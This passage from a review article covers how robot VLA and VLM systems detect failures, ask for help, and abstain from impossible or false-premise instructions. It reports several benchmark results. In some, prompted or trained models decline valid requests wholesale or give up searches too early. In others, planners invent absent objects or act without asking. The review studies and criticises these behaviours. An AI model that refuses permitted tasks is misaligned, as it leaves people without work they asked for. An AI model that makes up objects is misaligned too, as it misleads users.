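If the VLM assigns a 30% probability to the person being left-handed, and 95% to the right answer in either case, "none of the above" gets 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 32%, which may be enough to keep it in the set.

The researchers also changed how conformal prediction treats cases with several acceptable options. Their version ensures that the prediction set usually contains all of these options, rather than at least one as in KnowNo, so that the robot asks which of them the person prefers instead of guessing.

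### Success after questions and corrections

The researchers calibrated the system on 80 cases per task, with a target of 85%. They tested it with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task. A real arm put a cup in one of two bins or inserted a block into a hole, and a simulated arm placed a nut on a peg. The prediction sets met the 85% target.

| Task | Instructions | Policy alone | Uncalibrated VLM | Calibrated VLM with questions | After training on corrections |
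|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Cup | Ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block | Clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Block | Ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Nut (simulated) | Clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Nut (simulated) | Ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |

A single trial accounts for five percentage points, so the differences for clear instructions mean little. The differences for ambiguous instructions are larger and appear in all three tasks.

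The success rates understate one benefit of calibration, which is that the robot fails less often without asking for help. The appendix to *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* breaks down the results for the cup. In the 20 ambiguous trials, the uncalibrated VLM chose an action that failed in 8, while the calibrated one did so in only 2 and rightly asked for help in 5 others. Training on people's corrections made the policy more capable, and the robot succeeded in 16 trials, but it failed without asking for help in the other 4, up from 2 before the training. The numbers are small, but they suggest that after each improvement to the policy, developers should check again that the robot asks for help when it needs it.

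### A question or a physical correction

A person can answer a question in a few seconds, but a physical correction requires them to steer the arm with a hand-held controller. The system uses these corrections to train a small additional policy that adjusts the original policy's movements, so each correction can also prevent later failures.

The researchers compared the human effort their method required with that of two older ways of collecting corrections. They measured effort as the average share of each run's steps in which a person intervened. In HG-DAgger, a person watches every run and takes over when necessary. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests a takeover when several trained copies of its policy disagree.

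| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger needed the most effort in every task, probably in part because copies of a policy can disagree about movements that would all work. The comparison with HG-DAgger is harder to interpret. The measure favors policy steering by counting a question as only one step, however long the person takes to answer, but it favors HG-DAgger by leaving out the constant watching that method requires.

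The guarantee also assumes that the world model's predicted videos match what would happen and that the descriptions are accurate. If the world model predicts a successful insertion but the block would really jam, the VLM cannot detect the error. The researchers blame the lower success with the block and the nut partly on the difficulty of predicting precise contact. They tested diffusion policies trained for single tasks, so it is not yet clear how well the method works with a VLA that takes open-ended instructions.

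### Reading a VLA's internal features

A detector can also use a VLA's internal features, the numbers its network computes before it outputs an action. *SAFE* (2025) found that features from failing runs tend to fall in the same region even when the tasks differ. In one run, the features moved into this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE trains a small network to turn the features into a failure score. Training requires both successful and failed runs, but only their outcomes need labels. Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold that changes during a run, so that only a chosen share of successful runs trigger an alarm. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision, while drawing ten actions instead of one made the VLA π0 take 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

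The researchers measured how often each method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On simulated tasks the detector had not been trained on, two versions of SAFE averaged 77% and 78%. The best simple measure of distance between features reached 74%, methods that compare ten sampled actions reached 62–71%, and token probabilities reached 54–62%.

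The useful information in token probabilities seems to lie in how uncertainty changes from token to token. This may explain why *SAFE* got weaker results from them than INSIGHT did. *SAFE* reduced each chunk's tokens to an average or a maximum, and Karli and colleagues also got poor results when they used a single number per chunk.

### Asking often enough to reach a success rate

SAFE limits false alarms, but its threshold doesn't determine how often the robot will succeed with help. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold according to that success rate. Their system, R2-VLA, gives a VLA demonstrations from similar scenes as examples. A small added network uses the VLA's internal features to predict how far the planned movement is from what an expert would do. If the predicted distance exceeds the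 threshold, the expert chooses the action.

To find the threshold, the researchers run calibration tasks with each candidate threshold and count the failures. A candidate passes only if so few failures would be very unlikely were its true failure rate the highest they accept. For example, suppose they test ten candidates on 100 runs each, accept a failure rate of up to 20%, and allow a 10% chance of passing one or more candidates that exceed it. A candidate then passes only if at most 10 of its runs fail. Among those that pass, the researchers choose the threshold at which the robot asks for help least often.

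They compared several ways of deciding when to ask, using π0-FAST on four groups of LIBERO tasks:

| When the robot asks | Success | Decisions made by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the demonstrations look unlike the scene | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the entropy of its actions is high | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When the learned uncertainty is high | 72.0% | 49.0% |

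Asking for help based on the learned signal worked better than asking at random. With the same amount of help, it raised success by 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random requests. Gains were similar with other VLAs. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 57.4% to 68.6% with help at 33.3% of decisions, and that of the smaller MiniVLA rose from 51.8% to 62.8% with help at 20.8%. R2-VLA met its success target in 11 of 12 combinations of VLA and task group, and fell short by about one point in the other.

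Needing this much help would be a serious problem in a home. The "expert" in these tests was another trained policy, which can answer at any time, but a person who had to make half of the robot's decisions would practically be operating it. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST asked for help at 66% of decisions and still succeeded only 43% of the time. Perhaps the expert policy was itself unreliable on these tasks, or perhaps good actions scattered through a long task aren't enough to complete it. Liu and colleagues report that adding the expert's corrections to the stored demonstrations gradually reduced the number of requests.

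The learned signal can also be misleading when more than one action is valid, because its training target is the distance from the expert's movement. If the expert grasps a cup by the handle and the VLA reaches for the rim, the distance is large even though both grasps would work.

### How early the alarms come

Many common measures count an alarm as a success even if it comes after the bowl has hit the floor, when it is of little use. SAFE's scores, for example, use the highest value in the whole run. The researchers also marked when failures happened and found that SAFE could potentially raise an alarm beforehand, but they didn't count how many runs had an early alarm.

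In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini label the failure time in videos of failed runs, defined as the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or an operator would step in. They also built a detector, VLA-TuG, that learns only from the part of each failed run before that moment. They reasoned that a detector trained on later images learns what a failed run looks like, which does not help it predict a failure.

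The main score is the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Alarms unrelated to failure would score at most 20%. On unseen simulated tasks, VLA-TuG scored 39–48% and the stronger version of SAFE scored 30–51%. VLA-TuG had its largest advantage, 39% to 30%, when the tests involved an entire type of skill missing from training. On a real robot with an unseen task, VLA-TuG scored 26% and SAFE 25%. Both scores are close to chance and far below the 48% VLA-TuG reached on real tasks it had been trained on.

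The warning time can also be very short. *LM-X* (2026) describes a VLA that predicts its own uncertainty and raises an alarm when it rises abruptly. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 10% of successful runs, the alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure across seven real tasks. Without the model's broad pretraining, the average was 0.93 seconds. A robot can stop in that time, but a person can hardly read a question and answer it. The robot would therefore have to stop before asking, and if it checks for problems only between one-second action chunks, it may not stop in time.

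### Different failures need different detectors

Some detectors check whether successive chunks of planned movements are consistent. A VLA may plan 50 movements, carry out the first 25 and then plan another 50. The unused half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one, so a large difference between them suggests that the policy is behaving erratically.

This fails when a policy makes the same mistake consistently. In tests reported in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a detector of this type, STAC, caught only 44% of failures in which the robot moved steadily but didn't make progress. Adding a VLM that checked for progress raised the share to 93%, with 7% more false alarms and a longer delay.

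*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) checks for inconsistent action chunks and for internal features unlike those the VLA produces on its training data, and raises an alarm if either check is triggered. Neither check requires examples of failure, which can be expensive and dangerous to collect.

The researchers measured how reliable the alarms were across a range of thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. With a VLA called X-VLA, STAC scored 0.98 on a task with cups but only 0.18 on one with a drawer. The feature check scored 0.78 on the cups and 0.90 on the drawer, and the combined system scored 0.93 and 0.91. With another VLA, π0.5, the combined system scored only 0.63 on the cups and 0.68 on the drawer. Part of that drop may reflect how often each VLA failed, which affects this measure. Still, a detector that works well with one VLA may not work as well with another.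 *Tri-Info* (2026) likewise found that none of the existing detectors it tested was consistently reliable in new settings.

Alarm thresholds also transfer poorly to new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated theirs to limit both false alarms and failures that occur without a prior alarm. In 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target, no threshold could meet both limits, so the method returned none. When it did return one, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40–86% of those experiments, compared with at most 21% for the standard conformal methods. A developer would learn before deployment if a detector was inadequate for familiar tasks, but would still have to test it on new ones.

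### What an alarm tells the person

Even with reliable limits, the chance that an alarm is correct depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, 89% of the alarms are correct. If only 5% fail, 30% are correct, and a user may start to ignore them. Researchers often choose laboratory tasks that cause many failures, so a detector that works well there could be a nuisance on a more reliable robot.

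The person also needs to know what kind of help to give. VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which could help the robot choose between retrying, stopping and handing over control. On familiar tasks with a real robot, its top prediction was 171% more accurate than always predicting the most common type, but on unseen tasks it was only 8% more accurate.

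## Not acting on impossible or mistaken instructions

A robot told to put a bowl in the microwave when there is no bowl should abstain. Abstaining means not carrying out an instruction that is unclear, impossible or based on a false assumption. A robot that asks a question and waits for the answer is also abstaining.

A robot abstains when it doesn't act on a harmless request that it has no valid way to carry out as worded. This differs from refusing a harmful request that it could carry out, such as throwing a knife at someone, so a robot could be good at one and bad at the other.

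Abstention also differs from failure. Suppose the robot reaches toward the empty counter, closes its gripper on air and runs out of time. No bowl ends up in the microwave, just as if the robot had abstained. But the arm may have knocked over a glass on the way, and the person still doesn't know there is no bowl.

### Eight reasons to abstain

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboAbstention, a benchmark for VLMs that plan a robot's actions. Its instructions fall into eight categories, and the robot should abstain from acting on all of them. The last column gives the average abstention rate of the six main models tested.

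| Category | Example | Instructions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block", with several blocks on the table | 420 | 2.6% |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there", with no gesture or earlier conversation | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% |
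| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?", to a robot that can't smell | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 957 | 11.6% |

The missing bowl belongs in the first row. RoboAbstention uses "false premise" more narrowly, for instructions whose result is already in place.

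To build the benchmark, Yeke and colleagues took 250 images from each of five datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the visible objects and their properties, along with some objects that would be out of place in the scene. The researchers then used fixed rules to find combinations that would make an instruction invalid, such as an object too large for a container, and software inserted these into 171 sentence templates to produce 6,069 instructions. Other researchers can easily check the rules, but the rules can give wrong results if the description of the scene is wrong. If Claude wrote that a monitor was off when it was on, a valid instruction to turn it off would count as invalid.

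### How often planners abstain

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, abstaining on 39.0% of the instructions, compared with 26.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, 12.9% for GPT-5.4 and 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, the only one of the six built for robots, abstained on 16.5%. It abstained on 60.3% of requests that depended on personal taste, but on only 2.6% of requests like "move that over there". Its successor, ER 2, may do better.

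A language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, labeled whether each response was an abstention. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 97.5% of 200 sampled responses, so judging errors can't explain the low scores.

Yeke and colleagues also had a language model sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the largest group, 964 of about 5,300, GPT-5.4 picked one plausible object without asking. In 430 others, it made up an object, such as a red card beside a box, and described handing it over.

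Some of these "failures" might be acceptable in a real kitchen. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 proposed searching for a missing object and picking it up once found, which is often sensible because the object may only be hidden. If two red bowls are identical, the person may not care which one the robot picks up. But inventing a red card is clearly an error.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning turned off and 9.8% at the highest setting. When instructions involved missing objects, the rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may lead a model to devise workarounds instead of recognizing that no valid action exists.

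### Better prompts, and a missing control

The standard prompt instructed each model to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task and did not include an option to decline. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues added a list of conditions under which the robot should abstain. The abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding examples as well raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%.

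These gains show that the models can detect many invalid instructions if the prompt allows them to decline. However, the added list closely followed the benchmark's eight categories, so it may help less with problems outside those categories.

A more serious limitation is that RoboAbstention does not score models on valid instructions, so a robot that declined every request would get 100%. The prompt with examples included one task that the robot should carry out, but Yeke and colleagues did not test whether the models still carried out such tasks. The 93.6% could therefore come from a planner that recognizes bad instructions or from one that now tends to decline any instruction.

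### Spoken answers

AbstainEQA includes the missing control. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested robots that answer questions about a home instead of planning actions. For example, someone might ask whether the bathroom floor is wet when the robot has never been in the bathroom. If the robot wrongly answers "dry", the person could slip.

Such questions seem to be common. Wu and colleagues showed 50 people videos of homes and had them write 500 questions for a robot, and 32.4% of the questions lacked information the robot would need. Their benchmark pairs 1,636 unanswerable questions with 1,636 answerable ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, while people abstained on 91.2%. The gap was widest when several objects fitted the description ("What is on the white cabinet?"). People abstained on 88.6%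 of those questions, but no model abstained on more than 10.6%. Ambiguous objects were also the hardest category in RoboAbstention, so the weakness isn't specific to one benchmark.

Better prompts look much less effective when the test includes answerable questions too. A prompt about when to abstain raised the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, from 28.6% to 75.9% on unanswerable questions. But its accuracy at telling the two kinds apart stayed at about 60%, because it also declined many more answerable questions.

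The effect was even stronger for an agent that explored the home before answering. With the most detailed prompt, it abstained on 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, which would be an almost perfect score on a benchmark like RoboAbstention. The reported precision and accuracy imply that it also abstained on all 184 answerable questions. RoboAbstention tested different models on different tasks, so this result doesn't prove that the 93.6% has the same cause, but it shows why the control matters.

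Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain, and it reached 86.5% accuracy. When they replaced the images with random ones, it still reached 85.9%, as did a simple classifier given only the question's text. The model had learned which wordings tend to be unanswerable, such as questions with "who", and barely used the images. In a real home, the same question can be answerable in one room but not in the next. A model trained on RoboAbstention's templates could learn similar shortcuts.

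### VLAs that pursue an invalid goal

A planner can decline an instruction in words. Developers can also train a VLA to reject instructions that rest on false premises, but people can tell whether an ordinary VLA is abstaining only by watching what the arm does.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares how VLAs move when a task is valid and when it isn't. It alters the instructions for simulated LIBERO tasks so that each one contradicts itself, names an absent object, describes a false spatial relation ("the bowl left of the plate" when it is on the right) or demands something physically impossible. Each invalid run is paired with a valid run that uses the same policy and starting scene. The benchmark has 1,413 invalid tasks, each run with and without a prompt to check whether the task makes sense.

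The pairs make it possible to study failures. If a policy completes the valid task but not the invalid version, lack of skill at the original task is an unlikely explanation. The policy may have stopped pursuing the goal, or it may have kept going and then missed. Hou and colleagues distinguish these with several measures of movement. One measures how far the gripper moved toward the object of the original task:

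target approach = distance closed in the invalid run / distance closed in the valid run

If the gripper closes 38 cm in the valid run and 28 cm in the invalid one, the target approach is 74%. A second measure compares the gripper's two paths, after aligning them to allow for differences in speed:

trajectory similarity = e^(−average gap between the paths / 10 cm)

Identical paths score 100%, and paths 5 cm apart on average score 61%. A third measure is how much the policy's movements shrank. A robot that stopped immediately would close almost none of the distance and reduce its movement by nearly 100%.

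None of the eight VLAs came close to that. The table shows four of them, and its last two columns cover only cases where the policy completed the valid task but did not complete the original goal in the invalid run.

| VLA | Valid task completed | Original goal completed despite the invalid instruction | Target approach in failures | Reduction in movement in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 37.0% |
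| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% | 17.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 19.9% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 19.2% |

A high failure rate on invalid tasks does not show that a policy has refused them. OpenVLA completed the original goal in only 22.5% of invalid runs, the lowest rate of the policies compared, but when it failed, its gripper still covered over two-thirds of the usual distance to the object. Hou and colleagues call this pattern failed persistence, in which the policy keeps attempting the invalid task and then fails, for example by missing the grasp.

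Not every failure fits this pattern, and the measures varied widely between runs. Over the first 20 actions, the paths in failed runs were 65–85% similar on average, but some of that similarity is automatic because both runs start from the same position. The small reductions in movement are harder to explain this way.

The prompt to check the task reduced OpenVLA's completion of the original goal in invalid runs by 5.4 percentage points, but it also reduced success on valid tasks by 20.2 points. For π0-FAST, the reductions were 20.8 and 38.8 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these policies in general, without helping them distinguish invalid tasks from valid ones.

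### Starting without an instruction

This may be because demonstrations never teach VLAs to stay still. Some developers even delete the moments when the robot isn't moving. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving six trained policies no instruction. Each policy controlled an arm in a simulated kitchen where it could do ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove.

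All six policies moved in all 200 runs. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5–94.0% of runs, although nobody had asked for anything. π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, while one version of GR00T most often put the wine bottle on the rack. The instructions "do something" and "xxx" produced much the same behavior.

Jang and colleagues then gave two versions of GR00T the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen. The models completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs, so they clearly used the instruction. But when told to "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", they never held still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs.

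An engineer could easily block all movement when no instruction has arrived. That wouldn't stop a robot from acting on a misheard sentence or an impossible request, so Jang and colleagues tried three other remedies:

- They put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. This stopped none of the six policies, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. A fourth, SmolVLA, almost stopped following valid instructions, with success falling from 75.5% to 1.0%.
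- They compared the first action chunk for the given instruction with the chunk for an empty one, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. For five policies, this stopped at least 96% of runs with empty or meaningless instructions and at most 5% of runs with valid ones. For π0.5, it stopped 22% of the valid runs and let through 34% of those with "xxx".
- They trained GR00T to hold still when its instruction was empty, vague or random. It then completed no tasks on such inputs and rarely touched anything. But in two of three training runs, the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more.

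The training didn't help with instructions that named an object that wasn't in the scene. The robot started acting every time and completed some task in 66–70% of runs. It had learned to recognize text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not to check whether an instruction fits the scene.

These results come from one simulated kitchen, but they suggest that these VLAs treat any added text as part of the task, whereas a planner can treat "you may decline" as a rule about how to respond. In a layered system, the VLM should therefore decide whether to abstain, because a VLA may act on whatever the VLM passes to it.

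### Instructions that don't control the action

A policy may also continue with the original task because the new instruction has little effect on its actions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. The new instruction was valid, so the robot only had to follow it.

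In simulation, the four tested policies went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5–13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features that these two policies computed from the new instruction, and the classifiers identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The researchers call the difference between what a policy encodes and what it does a grounding gap. But the classifiers' accuracy is weak evidence that a policy "knows" what the person wants, since the features represent text that includes the object's name.

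Other measurements suggest where the information loses its influence. On real robots, the instruction made up 10–14% of the measured input to the part of the network that generates actions, and images and the robot's own position made up the rest. In both policies, training on the robot tasks also made the internal features depend more on the scene and less on the named object. Jiang and colleagues caution that none of this establishes a cause.

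The policies ignored the new instruction, which seems to conflict with the finding that GR00T switched tasks in at least 92% of runs. The training data probably explain the difference. The tasks that Jang and colleagues used all share one kitchen layout, so a policy must use the instruction to learn them. In the tasks that Jiang and colleagues used, each layout goes with one object, so a policy can learn the tasks from the images alone.

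A VLA that reaches for the usual object after an invalid instruction may have failed to detect the false premise, or it may have largely ignored the instruction. In the second case, teaching it to recognize false premises wouldn't be enough, because it must first learn to base its actions on instructions.

### Short instructions can be clear

A robot can also make the opposite mistake of treating a clear instruction as defective. People leave out what they consider obvious. "Wash the cabbage and place it on the counter" doesn't mention the sink, but few people would need to ask where to wash it.

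In *VagueBench*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote short versions of 1,303 detailed household instructions. They kept a pair only if three annotators independently agreed that both versions meant the same thing and that the short one was still clear. They then used a simulated home to test four VLMs and two methods of organizing a planner's work.

All six models did worse with the short versions. Success fell by 8 percentage points on average, with GPT-4o dropping from 49.1% to 39.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 43.5% to 28.4%. GPT-4o also returned a plan with no steps 18.9% of the time, up from 10.3%. In 270 trials with a real robot arm, success fell from 77.8% to 45.9%. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

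Qu and colleagues did not count questions, and an empty plan isn't a question, so the results don't show directly that such a robot would ask too many. But a planner that can't work out a clear instruction must guess, give up or ask. If engineers have told it to abstain when in doubt, it will probably ask, as KnowNo does when its model is unsure.

Qu and colleagues partly fixed the problem with a prompt that told the model to focus on the object and the desired result, and not to assume details that the instruction left out. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the relative drop in success shrank from 34.7% to 11.3%. Success with the detailed instructions also fell slightly, from 43.5% to 40.0%.

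Almost identical instructions can lead to either kind of error. "Put the cup back", one of VagueBench's shortened instructions, is clear if the robot has just taken the cup out of the fridge. RoboAbstention's improved prompt tells the robot to abstain when the instruction doesn't specify where something should go. That rule suits a benchmark in which each instruction comes with a single image and no history. In a home, a robot that followed it literally would ask where to put a cup it had picked up a minute earlier.

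## Training a policy to speak up, and wording the request

A detector like SAFE produces only a score, and a plain VLA doesn't generate language to accompany it. Developers can add a separate language model to word the request, or train the policy itself to speak. Either way, the person who hears the request has to be able to act on it.

### What robot training does to language

Most VLAs start as VLMs that can discuss an image, but training on robot movements can erase this ability. *CollabVLA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. InternVL2.5, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, scored 51.8 before robot training and 17.1 after a first stage that taught it to control robots and write short plans. OpenVLA scored 0 on MMMU and on every other language test listed in the paper.

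Training on movements changes the weights that the language ability depends on, and demonstrations do little to preserve that ability. Some can be imitated with little use of language. *LangForce* (2026) trained one version of a VLA with instructions and another with camera images alone. Across 24 simulated tasks, the first succeeded 47.8% of the time and the second 44.6%. When a policy can do nearly as well without instructions, training gives it little practice at noticing one that makes no sense.

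Demonstrations also contain almost no questions, so developers have to create examples of asking questions and then keep the robot training from erasing what the model learned from them.

### Three policies that learned to speak

*Ask-to-Clarify* collected images of objects that differ in only some respects, such as two blocks of different colors. For these images, a large language model, Qwen3-235B, wrote an ambiguous instruction, questions and answers, and the clear instruction that they lead to. *Ask-to-Clarify* trained a small VLM with 2 billion parameters on these dialogues. It then froze the VLM's weights and trained a separate network on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks to produce movements. A connecting module uses the instruction to adjust the image features that the movement network receives.

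The VLM switches between speaking and acting by ending its output with one of four markers. If it marks the instruction as ambiguous, the robot asks a question and waits. Once the answers resolve the ambiguity, the VLM writes out the clarified instruction with a second marker, and software feeds that instruction back to it. The VLM then outputs a marker to act if the object is in view, or a marker to refuse if it isn't.

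*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) focused on instructions with false premises. The team used 800 simulated demonstrations of each of nine tasks and replaced some of the instructions. About 20% of the demonstrations included an absurd request, such as opening "the top elephant". In about 65%, a tenth of the steps had an instruction that named something plausible but absent, such as a blue safe in a scene with a jar. The model learned to reply that it saw no safe and to ask whether the person meant the jar.

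Hsieh and colleagues trained the model to speak and move together in a single stage, which took eight hours on eight A100 GPUs. Software determines from the model's reply, without a special marker, whether the model has accepted the instruction, and carries out the movements only if it has.

Sun and colleagues' system, CollabVLA, is also meant to ask for help when its own actions go wrong. After the first stage of training, they added "reflection tuning", which teaches the model to describe what has happened and what is unclear. They made difficult cases by shuffling camera frames, adding objects so that several targets fitted the instruction, and altering actions or goals to imitate failures. In one case, the robot picks up the food before opening the microwave. Language models wrote the reflections, human annotators checked the generated images, and the researchers mixed in some real failures.

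During reflection tuning, Sun and colleagues froze the movement network and the VLM's original weights. They trained two small add-on modules, one for control and one for reflection, and a network that sets how much influence each has at a given moment. When the robot is running, the model writes a short reflection, and a small classifier then determines whether the robot asks for help. If so, the user sees the reflection, and the user's reply becomes part of the goal for the next movement.

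### How well they worked

Ask-to-Clarify controlled a real robot arm on eight tasks, with 20 trials each. It received ambiguous instructions and had to ask about them, while the VLA π0 received clear versions of the same instructions from the start.

| Task | Ask-to-Clarify, after asking | π0, clear instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Put a fruit on a plate | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Pour water from a cup | 98.3% | 93.3% |
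| Stack two blocks | 90.0% | 57.5% |

The robot clearly got the information it needed from its questions. The gap in the stacking task reflects movement more than asking, because π0 already had the information about which block to move. Two other VLAs failed every trial even with clear instructions.

When the developers kept training the VLM in the second stage instead of freezing it, the robot failed all 30 trials with ambiguous instructions and all 30 with clear ones. The failures on ambiguous instructions fit with the loss of language ability in other VLAs, but since the robot also failed on clear instructions, it isn't certain that forgetting how to ask was the problem. The robot also failed every trial when the developers froze the VLM but left out the connecting module.

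Hsieh and colleagues' policy caught every plausible false premise in the test and, averaged over the nine tasks, 95.6% of the absurd ones. (The paper's text gives 97.8%, which matches the average for both kinds together.) LLARVA, the VLA they built on, caught none. The policy succeeded on 42.7% of valid instructions and LLARVA on 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The policy therefore didn't reach its detection rate by refusing valid requests, though such refusals could still explain the high scores on RoboAbstention.

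With the jar, however, the policy always detected requests to close something else but failed every time someone asked it to close the jar itself. A user who answered "yes, the jar" would have accepted an offer the robot couldn't fulfil. The training covered requests with false premises, which are a separate problem from tasks the robot is unable to do.

CollabVLA kept most of its language ability, scoring 49.0 on MMMU. In simulation, it succeeded in 63.8% of trials at opening and closing drawers and 58.5% at picking up objects, compared with 55.5% and 50.8% for a version that couldn't ask for help. In successful runs, it asked for help an average of 1.9 times, compared with 7.2 times for a version of OpenVLA trained to ask. These averages don't include failed runs. The helper was a language model with a script describing the scene and the goal, so it was better informed than most passers-by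 would be.

CollabVLA's design made less difference in tests on two real arms. Sun and colleagues gave π0 the same training data and a similar classifier for asking. Out of four tasks in each category, CollabVLA completed 2.5 on average and π0 completed 2.3. The OpenVLA version completed 0.9 and asked for help too often. The examples of asking may matter more than the add-on modules, at least when the underlying policy is good.

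### Training the policy or attaching a trigger

*Ask-to-Clarify* includes a small comparison between its own system, which uses a trained model with 2 billion parameters, and π0 paired with a VLM with 72 billion. Both handled requests for objects that might or might not be on the table. When the object was there, the *Ask-to-Clarify* system succeeded in 27 of 30 trials and the pair in 25. When it wasn't, both refused in all 30. Training had given the smaller model about the same ability as one 36 times its size, which matters for a robot that has to run its software on board. But the large VLM needed no dialogue data, and an engineer could replace it with a better one without changing the policy.

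A separate help trigger, such as a failure detector, can take even less work. It doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can't damage the robot's skills, and developers can adjust its threshold in an afternoon. However, it needs labelled runs, and another component has to work out what to say. A policy trained to speak produces the question along with the decision to ask, but developers have to create the dialogues and check both its language and its movements after every round of training.

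A trigger can also use information that the policy ignores. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a simple classifier identified the type of prompt from the internal features of several VLAs with over 99% accuracy, even though the prompt hardly affected what they did. When researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. A trigger that used those features could stop the arm without retraining. It would work for unusually worded instructions, but recognizing the type of prompt doesn't show whether the bowl in the instruction is on the counter.

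### Whether a trained question reflects real uncertainty

A detector such as INSIGHT learns from runs in which the policy succeeded or failed. In the dialogues for Ask-to-Clarify and the false instructions in *Do What?*, the labels depend instead on how someone built the example. A scene with two similar blocks is labeled "ask" whether or not the policy would have had trouble with it. CollabVLA's data include some real failures, but many of its cases are also artificial. A policy trained on artificial cases can learn to ask in situations that resemble them without learning anything about its own chances of success.

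There is some evidence that this kind of training carries over to new examples. On 500 cases that Sun and colleagues kept out of the training data, CollabVLA scored 88.6 for its reflections, compared with 34.4 without the reflection data. But the cases probably resemble the training data in kind, and carrying over to a different kind of problem seems much harder:

- The version of GR00T that Jang and colleagues trained to hold still without a real instruction still set off after absent objects.
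- *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a VLM trained on 12,000 examples, half of which had a false premise about a valid image. The researchers then gave it valid questions about invalid images. Its failure rate was 73.9%, up from 44.7% before the training, while a model trained for that situation failed 6.1% of the time. This was a single training run.
- *VLN-NF* (2026) covers robots that search a building for an object that may not exist. Adding a "not found" action and training the robot to imitate examples of it can make the robot give up before it has searched properly.

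Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that their policy's replies are tied to the kinds of false premise in its training data. Each of their simulated scenes also goes with one task, so the policy could have learned that "jar" is the right word for one scene and "drawer" for another without checking which objects were there. A fairer test would put a safe in the jar's scene and see whether the policy stopped objecting to the word "safe".

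To test questions prompted by inability, a developer could keep the scene and the instruction the same but make the policy perform worse, for example by fitting a slipperier gripper. A robot whose questions track real uncertainty should then ask more often. If it asks exactly as often as before, it is responding to the appearance of the scene. None of the three studies from 2025 reports a test like this, and Sun and colleagues list a better-calibrated trigger for asking as future work.

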